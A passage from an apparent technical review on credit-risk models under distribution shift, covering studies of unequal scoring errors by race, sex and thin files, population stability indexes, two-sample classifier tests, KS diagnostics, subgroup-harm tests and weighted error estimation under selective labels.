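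The remaining possible cause was the risk model. The platform withheld its scores, so Coots and colleagues rebuilt the model from the same variables, using many small decision trees and leaving out race and sex. They predicted each borrower's risk with a version fitted to other borrowers from the same pool. The rebuilt model clearly underestimated risk for Black borrowers and slightly overestimated it for women. It was accurate for men and for the three other racial groups.

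Covariate shift does not easily explain this result. The rebuilt model was trained on repayments of these loans and tested on borrowers from the same year and the same lender, so its errors must have another source. A model that the platform had built beforehand might well have been out of date, because the loans ran through the pandemic and into 2022. But a uniform rise in defaults would not make a model underestimate risk for one group and overestimate it for another.

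When Coots and colleagues added the estimates of race and sex, both errors disappeared. The new model would lower approval rates by 3 percentage points for Black applicants and half a point for men, and raise them by 1.5 points for women and about 1 point for applicants from other racial groups. Average interest rates would rise by 0.8 points for Black borrowers and 0.3 for men. The AUC rose from 0.665 to 0.667, well within the margin of error, so a lender that checked only how well the model ranked applicants overall would not have noticed a difference. American lending law does not allow such a model.

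Missing information is the most natural explanation, though other causes remain possible. Race and sex may summarise patterns that the trees could have found in the other variables if they had been trained on more loans. A shift may also have affected the platform's actual model, in addition to whatever affected the rebuilt one. The evidence about the actual model is indirect. At any given interest rate, Black borrowers defaulted more often than White borrowers and women less often than men, which matches the rebuilt model's errors.

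Coots and colleagues suggest that some borrowers can turn to family or friends when money is short while others with similar recorded finances can't, but they do not claim to have found the cause. Bakker and colleagues looked at this possibility in survey data and doubt that money transfers between relatives and friends fully explain the differences in repayment.

### Thin files and noisy scores

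A credit score can be right on average in every group and still be worse at distinguishing who will default in one of them. Suppose 100 people have nearly empty credit files, 10 of them will default, and the model gives all 100 a risk of 10 percent. The prediction is right on average, but a lender that accepts a risk of at most 8 percent refuses all 100, including the 90 who would have repaid. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, argue that this kind of error is a major cause of unequal access to mortgages.

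They combined TransUnion credit records for 50 million people with property records and a marketing dataset that includes social and economic characteristics. Among mortgage applicants, VantageScore's AUC was 7 to 9 percent lower for minority or low-income people than for others. For example, a 7 percent reduction would lower an AUC from 0.85 to 0.79.

Blattner and Nelson divide the possible causes of unequal errors into three. Approximation error means the model fails to match the true relation between credit files and default, perhaps because the majority dominated its training data. Data error means the files are poor. Irreducible error is what remains when the model and the files are as good as they can be, for example because some people's incomes depend more on the state of the economy. What counts as irreducible depends on which facts a lender could collect.

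To test for approximation error, they fitted a separate model to each group. They also trained a single model with more weight on the disadvantaged groups, which is close to the standard correction for covariate shift. Either change should have helped if the model had the wrong form and had been fitted mainly to the majority. Neither reduced the difference in accuracy by much, whether they used logistic regression or machine learning with hundreds of variables.

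Blattner and Nelson then asked how much of the gap the credit files could explain. Minority and low-income applicants more often had few loans or short histories, past defaults, and only one or two types of account. These features accounted for about half of the gap. The rest was concentrated in files with no past default, and adding payday loan records did not explain it. They did find that default was harder to predict in some groups than in others, which they take as a sign of irreducible error.

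All of this requires knowing how refused applicants would have repaid. Blattner and Nelson first looked at the applicants' other debts, such as a car loan that someone kept paying after being refused a mortgage. Among approved borrowers, default on other loans was closely correlated with default on the mortgage. This is the proxy performance method again, and its weakness is that nobody can check whether the correlation holds among refused applicants.

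The second answer uses bank examinations. Under the Community Reinvestment Act of 1977, American regulators examine how well banks serve all parts of their local communities. Banks lend more freely just before an examination, particularly in the areas that count towards it. The same bank would have refused the additional borrowers at another time, so their repayment shows how risky applicants near the cut-off are. If a bank's screening were useless, these marginal borrowers would default about as often as its average borrower. A large difference means that the screening is highly informative. The method works if the timing of an examination is unrelated to how creditworthy the applicants are.

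Using this variation, Blattner and Nelson estimated a model of mortgage lending in which the bank sees each applicant's true risk only through noisy signals. The noise in credit scores had a standard deviation 2.2 times as large for minority applicants as for other applicants. A low AUC alone does not prove that a score is noisy, because AUC also depends on how widely risk varies within a group, but the estimate of noise accounts for such differences. If scores were equally precise for everyone, the gap in approval rates would shrink by up to half.

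The evidence against shift is good, but it concerns only how models rank applicants, so it would not reveal a model that understated every minority applicant's risk by the same factor. According to Bakker and colleagues, a 2024 version of the paper also finds no difference in default between groups of mortgage applicants with equal scores. Other researchers using mortgage data did find a difference for Black borrowers, so the question is unresolved. Mortgage applicants have better scores than the general public, which may explain part of the disagreement.

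In Bakker and colleagues' figures, Black and White Americans differ far more in past defaults than in how many accounts they have opened. By age 30, 94 percent of Black Americans have a credit file, and they have opened about 10 accounts on average, compared with 11 for White Americans. By the same age, 73 percent of Black and 36 percent of White Americans have recently been at least 90 days late on a payment, most often a phone or utility bill. Thin files probably matter more for recent immigrants and the very young, while for many Black borrowers an old missed bill makes it hard to tell who will repay and who won't.

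### Does a better formula help?

Albanesi and Vamossy (2024), in *Credit Scores*, dispute Blattner and Nelson's conclusion that better prediction methods cannot fix the problem. They built a machine learning model from 79 credit report variables, using quarterly Experian records for a national panel of one million households from 2004 to 2015. The model's average AUC was about 0.91, compared with 0.85 for a widely used commercial score. They calculate that the commercial score puts 41 percent of consumers in the wrong risk category, including 70 percent of those it classes as near prime, just below prime.

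The improvement was greatest for young, low-income and minority borrowers, because the new model did better for people with thin files, few types of account or past defaults. Albanesi and Vamossy also find that the commercial score gives too much weight to a short credit history. The length of the history explained 15 percent of the variation in the commercial score but 8 percent in their model's ranking. In contrast, the Federal Reserve Board's age-neutral test had suggested that the Board's own model, if anything, scored young people slightly too high.

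The two papers contradict each other less than Albanesi and Vamossy suggest. Albanesi and Vamossy compared two formulas and found that the better one helped disadvantaged groups most. Blattner and Nelson compared groups under formulas that were already good and still found a gap. These findings can both be true if current scores are less accurate than credit files allow, and if some groups' files also allow less accuracy than others'. Albanesi and Vamossy had individuals' ZIP codes but not their race, and relying on ZIP codes gave misleading results in the earlier test of VantageScore. Their result for minority borrowers is therefore less secure than their result for young borrowers, whose ages they knew.

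The comparison also cannot separate the effect of a better model form from the effect of more recent data. Albanesi and Vamossy refitted their model every quarter, whereas the commercial score came from a formula of unknown age, built under constraints they could not see. Some of the 6-point advantage may come from retraining, and that part would be a correction for shift.

The studies above offer only indirect evidence on whether a lender would reduce these errors by building a separate model for women or for people with no credit history. Blattner and Nelson's separate models for minority and low-income applicants hardly narrowed the gap in ranking accuracy. Coots and colleagues' single model with sex included did correct the overestimate of women's risk, because that error was in the level of risk and not in the order of borrowers. Both studies used past records, and no lender approved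 anyone based on the new models, so they cannot show how women refused by the old model would have repaid. To build a separate model for people with no credit file, a lender would need another source of data and repayment outcomes from enough of these people to learn how the new data relate to repayment.

### What a recession does to a model

Shift should be easiest to see in changes over time. In Albanesi and Vamossy's data, the commercial score's AUC dropped noticeably during the crisis of 2007 to 2009, while their own model's AUC stayed stable. Although they retrained their model, the version they used for borrowers in the second quarter of 2008 was fitted to records from two years earlier, before the worst of the crisis.

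Label shift alone would not have changed the score's AUC. Earlier work by Albanesi and others found that mortgage delinquencies rose markedly among people with high scores, as one would expect when layoffs affect people with spotless credit records. This suggests concept shift, although a change in the mix of borrowers can also change an AUC and may have contributed.

Mortgage default rates have varied widely with the year the loans were made. In *Learned Monotone Recurrent Features in Governed Credit Scoring*, Tan (2026) used loans that Fannie Mae acquired between 2004 and 2010, observing each loan after twelve months and counting it as a default if the borrower fell 90 days behind in the next two years. The default rate was 1.3 percent for loans made in 2004, 9.8 percent for 2007 and 0.4 percent for 2010.

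The economy is a likelier main cause of the rise in defaults than a change in the mix of borrowers. The mix surely changed, because lending standards loosened before the crisis and tightened afterwards. But for covariate shift to account for the whole rise, borrowers with files like those of 2007 would have had to default at an average rate of 9.8 percent in 2004, more than seven times that year's actual average. Tan's training loans, made up to 2005, were exposed to unemployment between 4.4 and 5.6 percent and rising house prices. His test loans, made from 2007 to 2009, were exposed to unemployment of 10 percent and house prices that fell 13 percent in a year. He did not compare borrowers with equal files across the two periods, so how much each cause contributed is unknown.

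Tan's main experiment shows how hard it is to turn such a change into covariate shift by adding variables. When he added the unemployment rate and the change in house prices to the model's inputs, its ranking of crisis loans got slightly worse, which is another example of the overlap problem.

Tan's second method, which did work, let the two series control how heavily the model counted a borrower's arrears and for how long, so that the same missed payment could count for more in a downturn. This raised the AUC on Fannie Mae's crisis loans by 0.015 to 0.021, and by 0.006 to 0.013 when he repeated the test on loans from Freddie Mac. A further test by state indicated that the gain came from adjusting the level of risk between loans of different years. On loans from the pandemic, when many borrowers were allowed to skip payments, the Fannie Mae gain was only a quarter to a third as large.

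The simplest way to improve the model was to add better data about the borrower. When Tan added three measures of how far each loan was ahead of or behind its repayment schedule, a conventional model's AUC on crisis loans rose by 0.016, about as much as the economic series contributed. The results also became much more stable. Refitting the same model from a different random start could change its AUC on crisis loans by 0.014 without the three measures, but by only 0.001 with them.

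### Stable ranking and wrong probabilities

Outside a crisis, a model's ranking of borrowers by risk can hold up well while its predicted probabilities become inaccurate. In *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction*, Shoeibi, Shabanpour and colleagues (2026) trained three kinds of model on 134,804 Lending Club loans from 2013 and tested them on 293,057 from 2016. The AUC on the later loans was between 0.62 and 0.66, slightly higher than on held-out loans from 2013. Models trained on 2016 loans had an AUC only 0.013 higher on average.

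But the default rate had risen from 15.6 to 23.3 percent, and the models predicted almost none of the increase. To measure the error, Shoeibi and colleagues sorted borrowers into ten equal bins by predicted risk and averaged the gaps between predicted and actual default rates. The average gap was 7 to 8 percentage points. Multiplying every borrower's predicted odds of default by the same factor, chosen to match the actual default rate, reduced the gap to between 0.5 and 3 points.

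If riskier-looking borrowers had caused the increase in defaults, the models would have predicted more defaults. The default rate rose by 7.7 points, so an error of 7 to 8 points implies that the predictions hardly rose at all. Based on their credit files, the borrowers of 2016 looked about as risky as those of 2013. The pattern is much closer to label shift than to covariate shift, with everyone's odds of default multiplied by about 1.6.

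The increase may not be real, because the published data leave out loans that were still running when the data ended. Suppose 156 of every 1,000 loans made in 2016 went on to default, as in 2013, but 330 of the good ones had not yet finished. The file would show 156 defaults among 670 loans, or 23.3 percent. If the missing loans were a random selection of the good ones, the result would look exactly like label shift even though no borrower's risk had changed. Shoeibi and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out an effect of this kind, since the release omits each loan's length and the date of the last update.

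The tests could also have missed small changes in the relation between files and default. When some of the 2016 outcomes were artificially altered to check the tests' sensitivity, the tests responded clearly only when 9.2 percent of the outcomes had been changed, and then mainly for one of the three kinds of model.

Ranking looks less reliable in a longer test. Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, used 1,347,681 loans made between 2007 and 2018, probably from the same Lending Club release. They fitted a model to the loans made before 2010 and followed it through the next nine years under four maintenance policies. In the table, calibration error is the average gap between predicted and actual default rates, in percentage points.

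| Policy | Average AUC | Average calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Never update the model | 0.608 | 3.5 |
| Recalibrate every year | 0.608 | 2.6 |
| Retrain every year on the previous three years | 0.661 | 2.5 |
| Retrain once and recalibrate twice, when the data have changed most | 0.641 | 3.2 |

Retraining every year improved the AUC by 0.053, four times the advantage that Shoeibi and colleagues found for models trained on current loans. The longer period must explain part of the difference, and sample size probably explains another part. Lending Club was a young company before 2010 and had made far fewer loans than it did later, so the model that was never updated was trained on fewer loans as well as older ones. This design cannot separate the two effects.

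The retraining figure is also better than a real lender could achieve. To score loans made in 2015, Rahman and Tabassum trained on the final outcomes of loans made from 2012 to 2014. A lender in 2015 would not have known most of the 2014 outcomes, because those borrowers would still have been repaying. Rahman and Tabassum do not identify which kind of shift occurred, and all kinds may have been present.

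None of these three tests over time measured errors by race, sex or age, yet a change that affects everyone's odds of default equally can still produce unequal errors. If the odds rise by a factor of 1.6 for everybody, a 5 percent risk becomes about 8 percent, and a 20 percent risk becomes about 29 percent. A model that has not been updated understates the first risk by about 3 percentage points and the second by about 9. A group with more members in the risky bands would therefore get credit too cheaply in the downturn. In the recovery the error would reverse, and the same group would be refused too often, though selective labels would make this hard to detect.

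## How a shift is detected and its harm to a group measured

Because defaults take about two years to appear, banks monitor applicants' covariates and scores for early signs that the population has changed.

### The population stability index

The measure that banks use most is the population stability index (PSI), which compares two distributions over the same bands, such as score ranges or income brackets. If s_i is the source population's share in band i and t_i is the target population's share, then

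PSI = Σ_i (t_i − s_i) ln(t_i / s_i)

The difference and the logarithm have the same sign, so no term is negative and a rise in one band cannot cancel a fall in another. By custom, a PSI below 0.10 needs no action, a value from 0.10 to 0.25 calls for investigation, and a higher value may mean rebuilding the model. Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues (2023), in *The Population Resemblance Statistic*, trace the index's name and both cutoffs to a 1994 work by Lewis and call the cutoffs arbitrary. Yurdakul (2018), in *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index*, objects that practitioners use the cutoffs without regard to how often they raise false alarms or miss real changes.

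Sampling alone makes the PSI positive. If nothing has changed, it behaves approximately like

(1/n + 1/m) × a chi-square variable with B − 1 degrees of freedom

for samples of n and m people in B bands, a result that Karasan and Hekimoğlu (2026), in *Statistical Properties and Power Analysis of Divergence Measures*, extend to related measures. With ten bands, the 0.10 level therefore gives a 5 percent false-alarm rate only if each sample has about 340 people. In a simulation by Potgieter and colleagues, samples of 50 people in ten bands reached 0.25 in 24 percent of trials although nothing had changed.

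They also complain that the rule misses real shifts in larger samples. With 500 people and a true PSI of 0.10, the measured value almost never reached 0.25. This objection is weaker, because 0.10 is at the bottom of the range where the rule calls for investigation, not a rebuild.

In large samples, significance tests can flag shifts too small to concern a bank. Du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023), in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, imagine samples of 100,000 in which the share of men moves from 50 to 50.5 percent. A standard test rejects stability with a p-value of 0.15 percent, although the PSI is only 0.0001. They suggest reporting the overlap between the two distributions, Σ min(s_i, t_i), which is easier to explain. Potgieter and colleagues instead test whether any band's share has moved by more than a tolerance the bank sets beforehand.

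None of this helps if the change affects only a small group. Suppose everyone in the three-band example starts with the old borrowers' mix, and then only a 10 percent minority moves to group H's mix.

| | Everyone before | Minority after | Everyone after |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk band | 10% | 60% | 15% |
| Middle band | 40% | 30% | 39% |
| Low-risk band | 50% | 10% | 46% |
| PSI | | 1.57 | 0.024 |
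| Share that coincides with the old mix | | 50% | 95% |

For all applicants together, the sum is

0.05 ln(1.5) − 0.01 ln(0.975) − 0.04 ln(0.92) = 0.024

and for the minority alone it is

0.50 ln(6) − 0.10 ln(0.75) − 0.40 ln(0.2) = 1.57

The minority's population stability index (PSI) is six times the level at which banks consider rebuilding a model, but the overall PSI is less than a quarter of 0.10, the level that calls for investigation. The overall PSI becomes statistically significant once each sample has about 500 people, but more data would not raise it to 0.10, so a bank that applies the customary levels would still take no action.

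The overall PSI depends roughly on the square of the group's share. If the minority were 5 percent of applicants, the same move would produce an overall PSI of 0.006, and the minority would have to be about 22 percent of applicants for the PSI to reach 0.10. Calculating the PSI separately for each group solves this problem, but small groups may have too few people for a reliable result. Karasan and Hekimoğlu recommend at least 400 people in each sample and at least five expected in each band. A bank that tests 12 variables in each of eight groups at the 5 percent level should also expect about five false alarms per review when nothing has changed.

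The PSI is also infinite if a band is empty in one population and occupied in the other. Karasan and Hekimoğlu favour the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two and stays finite. But a band that was empty in the source and now has applicants is a failure of overlap, so a lender should report it and not just merge it into its neighbour.

### Training a model to tell old applicants from new

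A bank usually calculates a PSI for the score and for each variable, so it can miss a change in how the variables combine. A classifier test compares all the covariates at once. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (2016) gives the procedure for two samples of equal size:

1. Label every old applicant 0 and every new applicant 1, and pool them.
2. Shuffle the pool and split it into a training set and a test set.
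3. Train a model on the training set to predict the label from the covariates.
4. Measure how often the model is right on the test set.

If the two populations are the same, the model cannot distinguish them, so its accuracy should be close to 50 percent. *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) gives the approximate distribution of this accuracy as normal, with mean 1/2 and variance 1/(4n) for n test cases. With 1,000 test cases, the standard deviation is 1.6 percentage points, so an accuracy of 53 percent or more would be unlikely by chance.

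Suppose that among both old and new applicants, half have a short credit history and half use their cards heavily. Each variable's PSI is then zero. Among old applicants the two traits are independent, so a quarter of people have both and a quarter have neither. Among new applicants, 40 percent have both and 40 percent have neither. A classifier that guesses "new" for anyone with both or neither correctly labels 80 percent of new applicants and 50 percent of old ones, so its accuracy is 65 percent on equal numbers of each.

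A change in how often two facts occur together matters for a scorecard that adds up points and has no term for the combination. The classifier needs to be more flexible than the scorecard to detect this change. A plain logistic regression on the two facts would miss it, because neither fact alone distinguishes old applicants from new.

The classifier also estimates each person's probability of being a new applicant. These probabilities show where the populations differ and can be used to reweight old loans. But the people used to train the classifier cannot also be used for testing, so the test is a poor choice for small samples.

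Dilution is still a problem. In the three-band example, the best possible classifier would be right 52.5 percent of the time. Adding group membership to its inputs would not help, because nine tenths of applicants have not changed and the classifier can do no better than chance on them. An even chance of a significant result would require roughly 1,100 test cases. Run on the minority alone, the best classifier would be right 75 percent of the time.

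### A detected shift need not do harm

Both methods use only X, so they measure a change in P(x), not whether the model is wrong for the people whose share has grown. After the minority's move, its PSI is 1.57 whether the lender uses the exact default rates or the straight line from the earlier example. Yet the minority's average error is zero with the exact rates, while the straight line understates its risk by 1.7 points.

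The PSI can also miss a change that makes a model's estimates wrong. If a recession doubled the default rate in every band but left the mix of applicants the same, the PSI would be zero and every estimate would be half of what it should be. du Pisanie and colleagues accept this limit and say that the stability measures they review are meant to detect a change in customers' attributes, not its effect on predicted default.

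They also describe a shift that comes from the records rather than the people. Suppose a scorecard treats more than two recent credit enquiries as a sign of high risk, and a new lender then checks the whole population for a marketing campaign. Everyone gains an enquiry without becoming riskier. The PSI for enquiries rises and the model becomes wrong, but the cause is concept shift, because people with three enquiries now default at the rate that people with two did before.

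A large covariate shift can coincide with better predictions. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) reports a test on 1994 American census data in which a model was trained on men to predict whether a person's income was high, then applied to women. Any test on X would have detected the change, yet accuracy rose by 9.5 percentage points. The paper attributes the rise to women's incomes being easier to classify at that time.

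For this reason, some researchers define a harmful shift by its effect on the model. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) describes a monitor that raises an alarm only if the model's average loss exceeds its normal level by more than a set tolerance. This requires loan outcomes, which a lender learns late. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) describes attempts to do without them, including a method by Amoukou and colleagues that trains a second model to predict the first model's errors. The second model learns from old outcomes, so a lender could use it to find new applicants who resemble those the scorecard already predicted poorly, but it would not warn the lender of new errors caused by a recession.

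### Tracing a fall in the KS statistic

Once defaults start to arrive, many lenders check whether the score still separates defaulters from good payers. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic measures this separation as the largest gap, at any cut-off, between the share of defaulters and the share of good payers who score below it. With the old mix in the three-band example, the high-risk band holds 20 percent of defaulters and 9 percent of good payers, and KS is 11 points.

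KS can fall for reasons that call for quite different responses. Wang (2026), in *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration*, sets out four steps for finding the cause:

1. Resample the loans from both periods many times to get a 95 percent range for the percentage change in KS. Continue only if the whole range is worse than the bank's limit, for example a fall of 20 percent.
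2. Set aside products and sales channels that exist in only one period, and reweight the old loans to match the current mix of the rest. Stop if the remaining fall is within the limit.
3. Train a classifier to tell old borrowers from current ones, use it to reweight the old loans to the current covariates, and recalculate the old KS. Stop if the remaining fall is now within the limit.
4. Attribute what is left to the model, whether because the relation between covariates and default has changed or because the model's form is inadequate.

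Wang tested the first three steps on simulated data. When two products' shares changed from 70 and 30 percent to 30 and 70 percent, KS fell from 59.8 to 45.8, and only a 1.5 percent fall remained after the second step. When the score became worse at separating borrowers within each product, a 47.2 percent fall remained, and the diagnosis correctly continued to the third step. The table shows the two tests of the third step.

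| What changed in the simulation | Old KS | Current KS | Old KS after reweighting | Classifier's AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A high-risk group grew from 35% to 75% of borrowers | 51.3 | 21.5 | 20.7 | 0.772 |
| The score separated borrowers less well, with covariates unchanged | 74.6 | 27.3 | 75.4 | 0.644 |

Reweighting explains the whole fall in the top row and none of it in the bottom row, as it should. However, the classifier's AUC in the bottom row is 0.644, when it should be about 0.5 because the old and current covariates have identical distributions in that simulation. Wang describes 0.644 as close to uninformative and doesn't explain it. The classifier was probably scored on its own training data. A bank that made this mistake would find covariate shift in every review, even when there was none.

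The order of the steps is sensible because it rules out chance and changes in the business before anyone rebuilds a model. The larger problem is that KS, like AUC, depends only on how the score ranks people. When the minority in the three-band example moves to its new mix, its KS rises from 11 to 19 whether the lender uses the exact rates or the straight line, because both put the bands in the same order. The line's KS therefore improves just as the line begins to understate the minority's risk. Label shift would not change KS at all. A bank that follows Wang's steps should also compare predicted and actual default rates, and should check both KS and this comparison by group where there are enough defaults.

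### Searching for the groups that lose most

Checking each group in turn requires knowing which groups to check. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, propose a test called SHIFT that searches for them. Write Z_S(x) for the model's average loss among source borrowers with covariates x, and Z_T(x) for the same average in the target population. For any subgroup G, the change in average loss is

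E_T[Z_T | G] − E_S[Z_S | G] = (E_T[Z_S | G] − E_S[Z_S | G]) + E_T[Z_T − Z_S | G]

The bracket is the part due to covariate shift, since it holds the loss at each x fixed and changes only the mix of x values. The last term is the part due to changed outcomes at the same x. The user chooses a minimum subgroup size and a tolerance for the increase in loss. SHIFT then tests, separately for each part, the hypothesis that no subgroup above the minimum size has an increase larger than the tolerance.

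There are far too many possible subgroups to test them all. SHIFT therefore uses one portion of the data to find the subgroup that looks worst and the rest to test whether its loss increased, so that the search does not produce false alarms. If the test detects an increase, a second stage tests whether a change in a few variables could explain it.

A lender could test for covariate shift before any new loan has defaulted, because the test needs only old borrowers' losses and new applicants' covariates. The test for changed outcomes has to wait until the outcomes of the new loans are known.

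In simulations with 8,000 cases from each population, SHIFT detected a covariate shift confined to one subgroup 94 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for the better of two standard tests. It detected a change in outcomes within a subgroup 56 percent of the time, compared with 26 percent for the better competing test.

Singh and colleagues also applied SHIFT to two real-world examples. In one, a model trained in Nebraska to predict public health insurance coverage was 13.7 points less accurate in Louisiana, and SHIFT found a subgroup, about half of Louisiana's cases, where accuracy fell by 19.4 points. Updating the model only for that subgroup, using only demographic variables, gave an AUC of 0.748, compared with 0.730 for retraining it on everything, though the margins of error overlap.

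In the second case, a model that predicts unplanned returns to hospital lost 6.1 points of accuracy when it moved from one hospital to another, and 15.4 points in a subgroup that made up 42 percent of patients. SHIFT flagged the number of emergency visits, which the two hospitals extracted from their records differently. After the researchers corrected this difference, the covariate test no longer found a significant loss. A credit bureau that redefines a field could cause the same problem for lenders.

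Neither case involves loans, and both measured loss by the share of wrong yes-or-no predictions. If a lender's model predicts "will repay" for everyone, that share equals the default rate. In the three-band example, the minority's default rate rises from 10 to 15.8 percent, so SHIFT could report a decline in performance even if every risk estimate were exact. Using the signed error Y − f(X) as the loss avoids this problem, because it averages zero at any x where the estimate is right. With the straight line, the minority's average signed error would rise from zero to 1.7 points. The audit data would also need to include group membership, since SHIFT defines its subgroups by the variables in the data.

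*DriftFair* (Hulcelle, Dong and colleagues, 2026) fits a decision tree to the model's mistakes and picks out regions of low accuracy whose definition includes a sensitive attribute such as sex. It classifies a shift as harmful if those regions hold a larger share of the new data than of the training data, or if a fairness measure gets worse. It then generates artificial cases to rebalance the training data and retrains the model.

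The warning signal is a good idea. In the three-band example, the straight line is least accurate in the high-risk band, where the minority's share rises from 10 to 60 percent, a change a lender could see at once. The retraining is much less convincing. Hulcelle and colleagues tested it on census records, predicting whether a household owned its home, and on COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants. The table gives the averages and standard deviations for a model already trained with fairness as one of its goals. A higher score means more equal treatment of men and women.

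| | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Home ownership, equal opportunity | 0.989 ± 0.008 | 0.990 ± 0.008 |
| COMPAS, equal opportunity (sole fairness goal) | 0.70 ± 0.21 | 0.71 ± 0.20 |
| COMPAS, equal opportunity (one of two goals) | 0.76 ± 0.12 | 0.75 ± 0.11 |
| COMPAS, demographic parity (one of two goals) | 0.94 ± 0.05 | 0.92 ± 0.05 |

Equal opportunity here compares the shares of actual positives that the model identifies, and demographic parity compares the shares of all people with a positive prediction. No score moved by more than 0.02, and two of the four fell. These results show no effect distinguishable from noise, although Hulcelle and colleagues conclude that their method guarantees fairness when the data drift. Some of the regions were also tiny, and in a comparison of California with Florida, the warning was based on three cases.

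### Estimating error before the new loans mature

A lender preparing to enter a new market wants to estimate its model's error there before it makes any loans. It has covariates for the new applicants, but it has repayment outcomes only for past applicants it approved, a problem known as selective labels. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (Ulichney and Coston, 2026) shows how to correct for covariate shift and selective labels together.

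Let L be the model's loss on one person, calculated from f(X) and Y. The aim is to find ψ = E_T[L], the average loss in the target population, where nobody's outcome is known. As before, D = 1 for an approved applicant. Let π_S(x) be the share of source applicants with covariates x who were approved, and μ(x) the average loss among those approved applicants. The method needs four assumptions.

| Assumption | Meaning for a lender | What happens if it fails |
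|---|---|---|
| Given X, approval is unrelated to Y in the source | Staff approved people only for recorded reasons | The estimate is biased, and the old data give no warning |
| P_S(y given x) = P_T(y given x) | Old and new applicants with the same file default at the same rate | The estimate is biased, and the lender finds out only when new loans default |
| π_S(x) stays above some positive number | Every kind of past applicant had a real chance of approval | Some weights become huge, and where the lender approved nobody, the estimate is an extrapolation |
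| p_T(x)/p_S(x) stays below some finite number | No kind of new applicant was extremely rare among past applicants | A few old loans carry most of the weight, so the estimate is unstable |

The derivation uses them one at a time. The average loss in the target is an average over x of the loss at each x:

ψ = E_T[ E_T(L | X) ]

By the covariate shift assumption, the loss at each x is the same in the source, so ψ = E_T[ E_S(L | X) ]. Because approval is unrelated to the outcome once X is known, approved applicants can stand in for all source applicants with the same x. This gives

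ψ = E_T[ E_S(L | X, D = 1) ] = E_T[ μ(X) ]

So one way to estimate ψ is to learn μ from old loans and average it over the new applicants. Bounded density ratios allow the same average to be written over the source population, as E_S[ (p_T(X)/p_S(X)) μ(X) ]. Finally, E_S(D·L | X) = π_S(X) μ(X), because only approved applicants contribute to the left-hand side. Dividing by π_S, which is never zero, and substituting for μ gives the identity

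ψ = E_S[ (p_T(X) / p_S(X)) × (D / π_S(X)) × L ]

The density ratio makes old applicants resemble new ones, and dividing by the approval rate makes approved applicants resemble all applicants.

Suppose the lender in the three-band example had 1,000 past applicants in the old mix and approved 25 percent of those in the high-risk band, 80 percent in the middle band and everyone in the low-risk band. It now wants to know the average error of its straight line for a group with the 60/30/10 mix. The proof also holds for a signed error, so L can be f(X) − Y.

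| | Density ratio | 1 / approval rate | Combined weight | Approved loans | Weighted loans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk band | 6 | 4 | 24 | 25 | 600 |
| Middle band | 0.75 | 1.25 | 0.94 | 320 | 300 |
| Low-risk band | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 500 | 100 |

The line's errors in the three bands are −3.6, 1.8 and −0.7 points, and their weighted average is −1.7, which is correct. These errors are calculated from the true default rates, but the outcomes of real loans are noisy. Because 25 loans carry 60 percent of the weight, the standard error is about 4.8 points, and the lender could not tell −1.7 from zero. With 100,000 past applicants, the standard error falls to about 0.5 points, which is small enough to tell them apart.

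In practice the lender must estimate the weights and μ, and mistakes in either would carry over into the answer. Ulichney and Coston's estimator combines the two routes. Written as separate averages over the two populations, it is

ψ̂ = average over target of μ̂(X) + average over source of ŵ(X) × (D / π̂_S(X)) × (L − μ̂(X))

where ŵ is the estimated density ratio. The second average is the correction term. It takes the amount by which μ̂ missed the actual losses on old loans and reweights those misses to the target population. If μ̂ is right, the misses average zero, and mistakes in the weights do no harm. If the weights are right, the correction removes the error in μ̂. When both are wrong, the remaining bias depends on the product of the two errors. For example, if μ̂ is 2 points too high everywhere and the weights are 10 percent too small, the correction subtracts 1.8 points and leaves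 a bias of only 0.2. The lender should fit μ̂ and the weights on different data from those it uses for the final averages.

The correction addresses estimation errors but cannot make up for a false assumption. In Ulichney and Coston's simulations, every method compared became more biased as an unrecorded factor came to influence both approval and outcome, or as outcomes changed for the same covariates. Their estimator stayed unbiased when labels were scarce in one tail of the source, and it had the smallest errors when more of the target lay in regions with few source cases. These results are reassuring where data are thin, but not for a lender with a hard cut-off, which has no outcomes below it.

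Their other experiments use records from American intensive care units, with one hospital as the source and three as targets. When they simulated the outcomes, so the true error was known, their estimator had the least bias at all three targets. Its total error was not clearly lower at every target, because a method that corrected only for covariate shift did about as well at one hospital, and a method that corrected only for missing labels did about as well at another. When they used real laboratory results, doctors had tested only some of the patients, so the true error was unknown and the experiment could show only that the methods disagreed. Nobody has reported a test on loans. Ulichney and Coston suggest applying the method to subgroups to assess fairness, which would require a lender to know who belongs to each group.

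### When group membership is not recorded

American lenders other than mortgage lenders generally do not record applicants' race, so an auditor has to infer it. The usual method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which starts with the racial make-up of people with the applicant's surname and updates it with the applicant's address:

P(race | surname, place) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(place | race)

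Suppose 40 percent of people with an applicant's surname are Black and 60 percent are White, and a Black American is twice as likely as a White American to live in the applicant's neighbourhood. The odds that the applicant is Black are (40/60) × 2, or 4 to 3, which is a probability of 57 percent. The formula assumes that, among people of the same race, surname is unrelated to where they live.

An auditor can then estimate a group's average error by weighting each applicant by the probability of belonging to it. Even if every probability is correct, this generally gives the wrong gap between two groups. Let p be the probability that an applicant belongs to group 1, P_1 and P_0 the groups' shares of applicants, and e the model's error for an applicant. Then

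measured gap = true gap − E[Cov(A, e | surname, place)] / (P_1 P_0)

The covariance is the relation between race and error among people with the same surname and neighbourhood. The weights cannot pick up that relation because they are the same for all of those people. If the gap is equally large within every surname and neighbourhood, the formula simplifies to

measured gap = true gap × Var(p) / (P_1 P_0)

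The fraction is 1 if the method identifies everyone's race with certainty and 0 if it gives everybody the same probability.

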